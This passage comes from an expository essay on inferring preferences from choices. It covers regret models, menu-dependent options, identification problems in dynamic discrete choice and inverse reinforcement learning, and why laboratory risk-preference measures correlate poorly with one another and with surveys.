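where λ sets the strength of the regret. Koch and colleagues report that this fits both choices if, for example, λ is at least 0.003 and separate draws settle the two gambles. With λ at 0.003, winning nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000 feels as bad as losing about $163,000. Even at the lowest value that fits, about 0.0023, it feels as bad as losing more than $10,000. This is hard to believe, but we can only notice the problem because the formula commits us to an amount.

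Bell's formula also commits us to a prediction about the second pair when one draw from 100 numbered tickets settles both gambles. Say tickets 1 to 25 pay $3,000 in one gamble, and tickets 1 to 20 pay $4,000 in the other. Tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing in either gamble, so they cause no regret. The other 25 tickets repeat the first pair, with a certain $3,000 against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. By Bell's formula, anyone who took the sure $3,000 in the first pair must therefore take the $3,000 gamble here. On our cruder redescription, where regret only follows turning down a sure thing, they should still choose the $4,000 gamble.

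### When every menu makes a new option

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also consider including the whole menu in the description of each option. "An apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" is then a different option from "an apple from a tray with two apples and ten pears".

With ten dishes, Eve needed only one list of ten options to cover all 1,013 menus. If we tag each dish with its menu, she has 5,110 options, each appearing on only one menu. We can give whatever she takes from a menu a utility of 1 and everything else on it a utility of 0, so none of her choices could contradict another. But after watching her choose from 1,012 of these menus, we would have no basis for predicting what she will take from the last one.

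The usual theory takes the other extreme and counts a dish as the same option whatever else is on the menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow anything in between. For each option, the economist must say on which menus choosing it counts as the same choice. For example, the economist could treat taking an apple from a basket of two as the same as taking one from a basket of five, but different from taking the last one. They prove that dividing options more finely in this way can remove violations of the standard conditions but can never create them.

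### Limits on redescription

In a 1975 critique of expected utility theory, Tversky warned that without limits on how we interpret the outcomes, we can always interpret them so that the axioms hold. We then learn nothing from the theory about how people choose or how they ought to.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several, because it leaves nothing for anyone else. The number of letters on a yoghurt's label does not justify a preference, so someone who prefers labels with an odd number of letters is inconsistent.

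Broome's rule is less helpful with the Allais choices, because people who disagree about whether those choices are rational are likely to disagree about whether the regret justifies a preference. The rule also makes consistency depend on judgements about good reasons, which supports Sen's claim that we can't assess consistency from the choices alone.

The rule has a bigger problem when it is used for prediction. Shoppers may react differently to "80% fat-free" and "20% fat", although both labels describe the same food and the difference in wording can't justify a preference. If they do, a shop that leaves the wording out of its forecast will order the wrong stock, even if we would call the shoppers irrational. Fumagalli's proposal, which Beck discusses, is more useful for prediction because it depends only on whether people's preferences track a feature, not on whether they should.

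A theory can misrepresent even a feature that people do track. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura handle Sen's guest by removing from the menu whatever politeness forbids and applying the usual consistency conditions to the remaining options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break the rules of politeness. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango but leave the last pear. Politeness is then one consideration the guest weighs against others, and we need to know how much it counts.

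### Reasons in place of options

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, replace the ranking of options with a ranking of properties. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being big. Others belong to the context, such as whether chocolate is on offer, or to the relation between the option and the context, such as being the last fruit of its kind.

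Nobody pays attention to every property. If P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) is the set that matters to the person in that context, the person sees x as

P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which is the set of properties on both lists. The person then picks the option whose set ranks highest. The context can change which properties matter, but the ranking of the sets stays the same everywhere. The model also forbids us to say that different properties matter in two contexts unless we can point to some listed property of the contexts that differs.

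Two of their characters, Pauline and William, show how this works. Both like big fruit and think it rude to take the last fruit of its kind from a basket. Pauline always puts politeness first, so she prefers a small fruit she can take politely to a big one she can't. William has the same ranking, but when he smells chocolate, he forgets his manners and cares only about size. Suppose we have watched them choose from two baskets and want to predict their choices from two more.

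| Basket | Pauline | William | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | Small apple | Small apple | Observed |
| The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear | Small apple | Big banana | Observed |
| Two small plums, one big mango | Small plum | Small plum | Predicted |
| The same, plus a small chocolate-covered fig | Small plum | Big mango | Predicted |

In the third basket, William sees two fruits that are small and polite to take and one that is big but not polite to take. He faced the same comparison in the first basket, so we can predict that he will take a plum, even if we have never seen him offered a plum or a mango. We could not predict this from a ranking of apples above bananas, because it includes neither fruit.

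The predictions depend on having found the right reasons. William may have forgotten his manners in the second basket because it held four fruits and looked full, not because he smelled chocolate. Both explanations fit the first two rows and lead to the same predictions in the last two. To separate them, we could add a plain small pear to the first basket, so that it holds four fruits and no chocolate. If chocolate was the cause, William will take an apple, and if fullness was the cause, he will take the banana. Dietrich and List prove that the model's boldest predictions are accurate if the explanation of the observed choices extends to the new contexts and no further property of the context matters there. If we had seen only baskets without chocolate, we could not have known that smelling it can make William forget his manners.

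The model also becomes empty if its list of properties includes "being this very option in this very context", because it then fits any choices, just as the menu tags do. Dietrich and List therefore treat the list as a separate hypothesis, and say that the ordinary theory relies on a similar one whenever an economist specifies the options.

### Coffee, tea and the right level of detail

Ann's habit of drinking tea before important meetings comes from an example of Thoma's. In it, Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are in the kitchen on both days. A flatmate who lists the options as "coffee" and "tea" can make these choices consistent only by supposing that Thoma is indifferent between them. But the flatmate knows that Thoma would still have chosen coffee the first morning and tea the second if the chosen drink had been slightly harder to find, and someone who is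 indifferent wouldn't take that trouble.

So the flatmate has to add the meeting to the description. To cover other mornings, the flatmate may also have to add whether the milk is running low, whether Thoma is late, how nice the coffee is, and whether there is a tea drinker in the house to impress.

According to Thoma, people's attitudes often lack this detail. In everyday life, we explain choices by broad desires, such as liking the taste of coffee or wanting to be calm for a meeting. Hausman replied that the flatmate only needs to distinguish mornings when staying calm matters from mornings when it doesn't. That description leaves out a lot, but the omissions are harmless as long as they don't affect the choices the flatmate wants to predict.

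Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees that such simplifications are often fine, but still objects that people may not have any attitudes at the level of detail that makes their choices consistent. Economists should therefore choose the level that best captures choices in the context they are studying, and only then ask what mental states might explain the pattern.

That is good advice for forecasting more mornings in the same kitchen, and Hausman could follow it too. But in a new context, such as Ann's job interview, the forecaster needs the broad desires. Thoma points out that these apply in many situations, which is partly why they explain more than a preference between two fully described mornings does.

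The cost of extra detail is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the flatmate records 16 mornings and sorts them by yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a meeting and whether Thoma is late. Thoma's choices count as consistent if they are the same on all mornings of the same kind. Someone who tossed a coin between coffee and tea every day would pass with probability

(½)^(16 − number of kinds of morning in the record)

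The table assumes that the mornings divide equally between the kinds.

| Features in the description | Kinds of morning | Mornings of each kind | Chance that a coin-tosser looks consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 in 16,384 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | Certain |

With four features, the test has no power. With a fifth, there are 32 kinds of morning, and the flatmate can't forecast the half or more that are missing from the record. A description with no features covers every future morning, but it will be wrong whenever there is a meeting. The best level of detail depends on how many mornings the flatmate has seen and how different the next ones will be.

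### Fixing the descriptions first

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to describe the options before seeing the choices to be predicted. This means writing down which features can make two options different and how to recognise those features on a new menu.

After watching Sen's guest choose among apples, we could settle on the description "last of its kind" and predict that the guest will leave a single pear but take one of two. If the guest takes the last mango, the prediction was wrong. We can then say that a very good mango outweighs politeness, but we have to test this on choices other than the ones that suggested it. Astronomers have tested explanations in the same way. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier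 later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury, but nobody ever found it.

For the Allais choices, the rule requires fixing the utilities of 100, 78, 0 and −20 before anyone sees the numbered tickets. The crude version of regret and Bell's formula then make opposite predictions, so at least one of them will be wrong about any given person.

An economist can write down menu tags in advance, as the rule requires, and still predict nothing. So the descriptions must also make new menus overlap with old ones, either because some of the same options appear on both or because the new options have properties that the person has already ranked.

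The rule permits features that Broome's would exclude. A shop may treat "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as different options if it does so before seeing the sales figures, because it is only trying to predict what people will buy.

In the coffee case, the hard part is deciding what a description covers. If the flatmate writes "important meeting", it isn't clear whether a job interview counts. "Anything that makes Thoma nervous" covers the interview and predicts tea. It also covers a first date or a visit to the dentist, so the flatmate has more chances to be wrong.

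## What do choices leave undetermined?

Lena rents an umbrella for the day for $1. She may think rain is 50 per cent likely and mind getting wet as much as losing $3. Or she may think rain is only 10 per cent likely and mind getting wet as much as losing $15. Either way, going without an umbrella would be as bad, on average, as losing $1.50, so it makes sense for her to pay $1.

She then visits a city where everyone knows that rain is 60 per cent likely, and where umbrellas cost $2. If getting wet is as bad as losing $3, her expected loss from going without an umbrella is $1.80, so she doesn't buy one. If it is as bad as losing $15, her expected loss is $9, so she does. Both accounts describe the options the same way, so fixing the descriptions in advance doesn't help us choose between the accounts.

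Watching her choose at other prices at home wouldn't help either. If p is her probability of rain and L is how much she minds getting wet, she rents whenever the price is below p · L. We can learn from her choices that p · L is 1.5, but every pair of numbers with that product fits them perfectly. In the new city she rents if 0.6 · L is above 2, which is true only if p was below 0.45. So the forecast depends on how likely she thought rain was at home, which we can't learn from her choices there. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data and the assumptions leave more than one possible value.

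### Separating beliefs from utilities

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real frequencies. If it rains on 10 per cent of days where Lena lives, the economist sets p at 0.1, concludes that L is 15 and predicts that she will rent an umbrella in the new city. But if Lena remembers last month's storms and puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, the prediction is wrong, even though the model fits everything she did at home. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call rational expectations a strong assumption.

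Researchers can also start from a known utility and infer people's beliefs from their choices. In a 2025 study described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players. It is reasonable to assume that a server cares only about winning the game, so where players aim their serves can reveal how they think direction affects their chances. The researchers still had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

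The simplest experiment for Lena is to watch her on a day when she has just read a forecast she trusts. If the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain and she would pay up to $1.80, then L is 3.

We could also offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If a dollar is worth the same to her in wet and dry weather, she should pay up to 50 cents for the ticket if she thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, and only 10 cents if she thinks it is 10 per cent likely. But suppose she thinks rain is 10 per cent likely and a dollar is worth nine times as much to her when it rains, because she needs taxis. The ticket is then worth 0.1 · 9 = 0.9 to her, and a sure dollar is worth 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8. She pays up to 50 cents, just like someone who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and always values a dollar the same. Economists call utility that varies with circumstances in this way state-dependent.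 More bets on rain won't reveal it, because they all pay her in the same weather.

Insurers have the same difficulty, since people may buy a lot of cover because they expect a loss or because they are cautious. Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, show that choices from varied menus can separate the two without using claims records or assuming rational expectations. Suppose someone might lose $1,000 and has already insured $999 of it. Insuring the last dollar barely changes her risk, so if she thinks the loss is 10 per cent likely, she will pay about 10 cents for it however cautious she is. Her caution has more effect on what she will pay for the first few hundred dollars of cover.

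Starc and colleagues prove that this kind of separation is complete in the textbook model, which has only one possible loss. In data from the Massachusetts Health Insurance Exchange, they could only bound the mix of customers, and couldn't rule out that everyone had the same preferences. The argument about the last dollar also holds only if money is worth the same whether or not the loss happens, which is doubtful when the loss is an illness.

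### Separating mistakes from aims

Even if we know what people believe, their choices may not show what they want, because they may choose badly. Dan picks an expensive health plan from a list of forty. He may want the extra cover, or he may have stopped reading after the first few plans. If the insurer cuts the list to four clearly described plans, he will keep the expensive one in the first case and may well switch in the second.

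Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general, with a view to machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who sees the behaviour π looks for a pair with

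p(R) = π

Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function R fits the person's behavior, because some planner turns R into the person's policy π. The observer in the proof already knows everything the person would do in that environment, so collecting more data there wouldn't help.

Preferring the simplest pair doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Any pair that fits also generates the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and several absurd pairs are hardly more complicated. In one, Dan wants nothing at all, and his planner produces his actual behaviour regardless of what he wants. In another, he gets one point for doing exactly what he does, and his planner always takes the action with the most points right now.

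A sensible account of Dan would have to include how quickly his attention fades and how much the first price on the list sways him, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. Their other result is firmer. If we reverse all of Dan's rewards and give him a planner that pursues the opposite of his rewards, he behaves exactly as before, and the program is only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether Dan wants something or its opposite.

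This ambiguity matters less for forecasting Dan's choices than for helping him. The reversed pair predicts the same choices as the original in every new context, as long as both the planner and the rewards carry over. But it would be disastrous for a machine to rely on the reversed pair when trying to give Dan what he wants. The pair that awards a point for whatever he does naively extrapolates from his past choices, predicting that he will do the same thing even when the consequences change.

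Forecasters do have a problem when a new context changes the planner but not the rewards, as the shorter list may for Dan. They then have to assume something about which of his choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and say we can't deduce them from behaviour alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's questions were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

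### Choices over time

Even if people make no mistakes and we know what they all believe, their choices can still leave utility undetermined when they act partly for the sake of the future.

Each month, Omar can service his bike or skip the service. If he services it, it will be good next month, and if he doesn't, it will be worn. We watch him for years, and he services it in 95 per cent of months, whether it is good or worn.

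One explanation is that Omar services the bike to keep it in good condition. A good bike is worth 10 a month to him, the work is worth −6, and he counts next month's benefits at 0.9 of their value, so servicing is better than skipping by 0.9 · 10 − 6 = 3. The other explanation is that servicing is his hobby. He doesn't care what condition the bike is in, but he enjoys an evening with his tools, which is worth 3 to him.

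| Bike now | Action | Reward if practical | Reward if a hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Service | 4 | 3 |
| Good | Skip | 10 | 0 |
| Worn | Service | −6 | 3 |
| Worn | Skip | 0 | 0 |

Economists usually add a random term to the utility of each option. With the formula we used for the commuters, if servicing the bike has an advantage of d over skipping it, Omar services it with probability eᵈ/(1 + eᵈ). When d is 3, this probability is about 95 per cent, so both explanations also predict that he skips about 5 per cent of the time.

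Then Omar moves to the coast, where salt air wears out a serviced bike half the time. If the practical explanation is right, servicing is now worth 0.9 · 0.5 · 10 − 6 = −1.5, so he does it in only 18 per cent of months. If servicing is a hobby, he still does it in 95 per cent of months.

The two columns of rewards are an instance of a general result. Take any reward r(s, a) for action a in state s, and let h(s) be any number attached to each state. If β is the discount factor, which is 0.9 for Omar, the new reward

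r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour. Setting h at 10 for a good bike and 0 for a worn one turns the practical column into the hobby column. For example, servicing a good bike goes from 4 to 4 + 9 − 10 = 3. Over time, the amount added for next month's state cancels the amount subtracted when next month arrives. All that remains is −h of the state Omar started in, which is the same for every plan, so his ranking of plans can't change.

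Machine learning researchers call this reward shaping, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Recovering rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning and dynamic discrete choice in economics. Kang (2026) writes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two communities have been working on exactly the same probabilistic model under different names.

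The forecasts for the coast differ because the hobby column has a fixed 9 for servicing, as if a service always led to a good bike. If Omar received the 9 only when the bike was good the next month, its expected value would fall with the chance of a good bike, and the forecasts would match again. An observer who infers a reward for each action can't tell how much of that reward depends on the result.

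### How much is missing

Economists had already reached the same conclusion in a different way. John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic models of this kind are generally not identified. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that to identify one, an economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random moods, and the present and future utility of one reference option. Only one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data, but if the economist fixes these things differently, a different set fits equally well.

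We can check this by counting. Omar has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards, but we observe only two frequencies, one for each state. That leaves two numbers free. One raises or lowers all four rewards together and doesn't matter. The other is how much he values a good bike, which determines what he will do at the coast.

The discount factor is just as hard to determine. The hobby column fits whether Omar cares about next month or ignores it. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the general point that every model of this kind fits the same data as some model in which people ignore the future.

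Many economists fill the gap by setting the utility of one option to zero in every state. Doing this for skipping gives the hobby column, the only one of Omar's possible reward tables with a zero in both "skip" rows. If Omar is practical, this convention fits his choices at home perfectly but forecasts 95 per cent at the coast, where the true figure is 18 per cent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

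Assigning a fixed value to one option is more believable in some cases than in others. Rawat and Rust discuss Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction. Someone who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, now or later, so zero is a reasonable value for stopping. Economists don't have to fix the value of a single option, though. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that fixing the average reward in each state under some reference way of behaving is enough.

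### Forecasts that don't need the missing number

Some forecasts are the same whichever utilities we pick, as long as the model fits the data. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call these forecasts identified. The table shows how often Omar would service his bike after each of four changes.

| Change | If practical | If a hobby |
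|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Someone pays him 2 for each service | 99% | 99% |
| A subsidy halves the cost of servicing | Almost 100% | 82% |
| A service works 95% of the time | 93% | 95% |
| A service works half the time | 18% | 95% |

The payment of 2 is safe because it raises the advantage of servicing by the same amount in both cases. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that any change that adds fixed amounts to people's payoffs is safe, as long as the forecaster can state the amounts before estimating the model. Removing an option is also safe if the remaining actions have the same consequences as before.

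The percentage subsidy has opposite effects in the two cases. In the practical case, it cuts the cost from 6 to 3. In the hobby case, the cost is −3 because Omar enjoys the work, so halving it to −1.5 makes the work less attractive and he does less of it. The forecaster would then predict that subsidizing bike servicing makes people do less of it. If the cost were a $20 kit, the subsidy would be a fixed $10 and this problem would disappear.

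Economists have made forecasts of this unsafe kind. In models of firms that enter and leave a market, they often assume that either fixed costs or the scrap value of a closed firm is zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated such a market and found that setting the scrap value to zero can make the estimated cost of entry negative. The model may then predict the wrong direction for a percentage subsidy's effect. Rust's well-known 1987 model of bus engine replacement also depends on such assumptions. Rust used it to forecast how many engines the operator would replace at different costs. If the costs rise by a percentage, the choice data can't determine that forecast without those assumptions.

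The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from American farmland. In 2013, Scott estimated a model of whether landowners plant crops, and assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland sale prices, as a measure of how much owners valued the land's future, and rejected this assumption about utility. Correcting it did not change the forecast of how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertilizer tax, the original and corrected models disagreed even about the direction of the response.

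Giving one group of people another group's utilities is usually unsafe as well. It works if the two groups' actions have the same consequences and the economist replaces all the utilities, not just some. Forecasts with new consequences, such as Omar's move to the coast, generally fail, but they can work if the economist has the right formula for part of the utility. For example, a model of firms can forecast the effect of more volatile demand if demand doesn't depend on what the firm does and the economist knows the form in which profits depend on demand. Forecasts of behaviour and welfare are both safe for fixed payments, but welfare forecasts are otherwise less reliable, because models that predict the same behaviour can give different estimates of how much better off people will be.

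When a forecast isn't identified, the forecaster can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say that only a narrow set of forecasts from dynamic models has a single answer, and ask how much we can learn about the others. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, takes a similar approach to predicting how an adversary's radar will respond. Krishnamurthy keeps every utility function that satisfies Afriat's inequalities, rather than only the one that fits best, and puts intervals around the predictions.

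If Omar is partly practical and partly a hobbyist, the range for the coast runs from 18 to 95 per cent, which is accurate but too wide to be much use. Outside evidence can narrow it, as the land prices did for farms. If he regularly pays 8 a month to borrow a good bike when his own is worn, a good bike must be worth at least 8 to him, and the range narrows to 18 to 35 per cent.

### Watching people in more than one environment

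We could also watch Omar at the coast. If he services the bike in 18 per cent of months there, he is practical, and we can forecast what he will do in a third place. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that if we know how someone behaves in two sufficiently different environments, we can recover the rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

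The environments have to differ in what people's actions lead to. We would learn nothing about Omar from a town with steeper hills if a service there kept the bike in good condition for just as long. Two people with the same rewards can replace two environments if they discount the future differently. Suppose Omar's sister shares his tastes but counts next month at half its value. If they both service their bikes for practical reasons, she does so in 27 per cent of months, and if they both do it as a hobby, in 95 per cent. But we would have to know that they share the same tastes, which is a strong assumption to make about siblings.

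In machine learning, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learnt under one set of consequences may recommend the wrong actions under any other. The proof rules out a guarantee, but small changes may still do little harm. In Omar's case, if a service works 95 per cent of the time instead of always, the two forecasts are only two or three points apart. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learnt from one person's behaviour still works after small changes of this kind. It also gives conditions under which a reward learnt from two people in sufficiently different environments works after any change.

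Such observations are hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. The coast is a good place to watch Omar because the two explanations predict such different behavior there. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a procedure in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The procedure first goes through all the available environments to estimate the rewards reliably, then picks environments that will reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove that, with enough observations, the resulting rewards transfer to any new consequences, and in their experiments the procedure needed significantly fewer observations.

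Without a second environment, researchers can restrict what the rewards may depend on. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained to imitate expert behaviour then failed completely, but one whose reward came from a method designed to separate the goal from the environment learnt to crawl. The proof behind that method assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the results of actions are certain. For Omar, restricting rewards to the state would rule out the hobby, but also the 6 that servicing costs him.

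All these results assume that rewards stay the same across environments. Data from two environments can sometimes conflict with this assumption. Any fixed rewards that fit Omar's behaviour at home imply that he services a good bike as often as a worn one at the coast too. If he services worn bikes much more often there, either his rewards have changed or the model is wrong in some other way.

### Conditions for a forecast in a new context

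A forecaster who wants to use a fitted utility function in a new context therefore needs the following:

- **Beliefs.** The forecaster knows what people believed when they made the original choices and what they will believe in the new context, or has choices that separate beliefs from utilities.
- **Mistakes.** People make the same kinds of mistake in both contexts, or the forecaster has a defensible assumption about how their mistakes will change.
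- **Utilities.** The part of utility that the forecast uses stays the same.
- **Identification.** Every utility function that fits gives roughly the same forecast, or the forecaster has evidence to choose between them, such as behaviour in a sufficiently different environment or the price of something that people value for its future use.

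## Do laboratory measures of preference agree with one another and with behaviour outside?

Every forecast for a new context assumes that some part of people's utility will stay the same. We can test this by measuring the same people's preferences in several ways and comparing the results. Most of this research is about risk.

### Four ways to measure caution

Researchers often use a price list. On each row, Ann chooses between the coin toss for $100 and a sure sum, which rises by $10 per row. If she takes the toss over $35 but takes $45 over the toss, her risk-aversion coefficient is between 0.13 and 0.34. In a popular variant by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, both options are lotteries. In one version, the safe lottery pays 80 or 70 points and the risky one pays 192.5 or 5. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rises from 10 per cent on the first row to 100 per cent on the last.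 Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the risky lottery at 40 per cent, while someone with a coefficient of 0.5 switches at 60 per cent.

Other researchers ask people directly for a price. In a procedure devised by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, Ann owns a lottery ticket and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. A computer then draws a price at random, and if it is at least as high as hers, she sells at that price. Her answer affects whether she sells but not the price she gets if she does, so she does best to answer honestly.

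Bids in auctions can also reveal how cautious people are. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A higher bid makes winning more likely but less profitable, so cautious people bid more. Suppose four bidders all have the utility curve xᵃ, and each privately learns what the prize is worth to them, with every value from $0 to $100 equally likely. In equilibrium, each bids 3/(3 + a) of their value. That is 75 per cent if they don't mind risk (a = 1), 80 per cent with Ann's exponent of 0.76, and 86 per cent with an exponent of 0.5.

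In a portfolio task, people divide money between assets, as in the Dutch experiment with the blue and red accounts. Someone who doesn't mind risk puts everything in the account where points are cheaper, and a cautious person spreads the points more evenly.

If Ann has one utility curve for money, all four tasks should give her roughly the same coefficient.

### The same people in different tasks

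By 1990, economists had noticed that people appeared risk-averse in first-price auctions but risk-seeking when they named selling prices, though different people had done each task. *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions* recounts that Mark Isaac and Duncan James therefore gave both tasks to the same people, in a study published in 2000. Most of them showed the same pattern, and a few showed the reverse.

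In *Risk preference instability across institutions* (2005), Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe added an auction in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. All their participants looked fond of risk in this auction and cautious in the first-price auction. In the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, some looked cautious and others didn't.

This is strong evidence that the level is not stable, at least for coefficients estimated in the usual way. But people may bid high for reasons other than caution. They may dread learning that they lost to a bid they could have beaten, or overestimate how much others will bid.

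In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, giving 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin six tasks for real money. The tasks included two kinds of price list, a balloon game in which people earn more with each pump but lose their earnings if the balloon bursts, and a card game in which they turn over cards until they stop or hit a loss. Nobody took more risk in the balloon game than someone maximising average winnings would, but 79 per cent did in the card game. Only 13 per cent of people were cautious in all six tasks, compared with about 9 per cent when the researchers shuffled people's results at random within each task.

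People's ranks were not much more stable. The correlations between tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that in about 54 per cent of pairs of people, the one who took more risk in one task would also take more in another. Even at the highest correlation, this would be true of only a little over 60 per cent of pairs.

Pedroni and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to three of the tasks, because a more flexible model might find stability that these simple scores miss. The fitted parameters barely correlated between tasks. The typical person gave losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as much weight as equal gains in two of the tasks, but only 0.43 times as much in the card game.

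*The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* tests whether people show the same level of risk aversion in different tasks. The researchers had 198 people do four tasks and worked out the range of risk-aversion coefficients that fitted each person's choices in each task. On average, a person's ranges overlapped in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks. The result was similar when the researchers combined choices drawn at random from different participants.

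### Why survey questions do better

Researchers can also ask people how willing they are to take risks. Economists have often distrusted the answers because people lose no money by giving a wrong one. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures in the same 1,507 people. The measures included tasks, survey questions and reports of actual behaviour, such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The table shows the average correlations, and how closely the results for each type of measure matched when 109 people repeated everything six months later.

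| | With survey questions | With reported behaviour | With tasks | With itself after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Reported behaviour | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Frey and colleagues then fitted a model that splits each score into a general factor, factors for narrower areas such as health or driving, and a remainder. The general factor accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in the measures. People's scores on it six months apart correlated at 0.85, so it is a fairly stable trait. But it comes almost entirely from survey questions and reported behaviour, and explains little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. Choices between lotteries share a small factor of their own, which was much less stable.

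Survey answers may agree with one another partly because people have a fixed and possibly wrong picture of themselves. Frey and colleagues respond with evidence on a related trait, impulsivity. People's own reports of their impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with reports from others who know them, while laboratory tasks correlate with those reports at only about 0.1. The survey answers therefore don't just reflect mistaken beliefs people have about themselves.

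However, we can't put a survey answer into a utility function. If Ann rates her willingness to take risks at 4 out of 10, an insurer can't work out from that how much she would pay for cover. Survey measures have better evidence that people's ranks are stable, but they provide the least information about the levels of people's preferences, which economists need for most forecasts.

A much larger dataset shows the same contrast. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 579,114 people. Their estimate of reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error, was 0.61 for survey questions and 0.25 for tasks. Survey questions correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, and tasks at 0.20. Correlations between different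 types of measure were about 0.1 or lower.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

With a reliability of 0.25, tasks could agree far better than they seem to. Suppose that caution is a single trait with a variance of 1 across people, and that two tasks each add unrelated noise with a variance of 3. Each score then has a variance of 4, of which only a quarter is real. The two scores have only the trait in common, so they correlate at 0.25, although both tasks measure exactly the same thing. In general,

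observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one task × reliability of the other)

In *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?*, Perez, Hollard and colleagues (2019) used repeated answers to the Holt and Laury list, a standard risk-aversion task, to estimate how noisy it is. They found that the noise roughly halves the estimated effect of risk aversion on anything else. Two lists this noisy would correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measured the same trait.

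Applying the formula to the averages from Bagaïni and colleagues gives a true correlation of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 between tasks, but at most about 0.1/√(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.26 between tasks and survey questions. The calculation is rough because the averages come from different sets of measures, but it suggests that noise might hide most of the agreement between tasks while explaining little of their disagreement with surveys. Frey and colleagues also found that the gap between tasks and surveys remained after they corrected for noise.

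The estimate for tasks depends heavily on which tasks we include. In Frey and colleagues' data, the same formula gives only 0.08/0.46, or 0.17. Their tasks included balloons, cards and a traffic test, while most of the tasks in the larger set were about money. Perhaps similar tasks measure nearly the same thing and very different ones don't.

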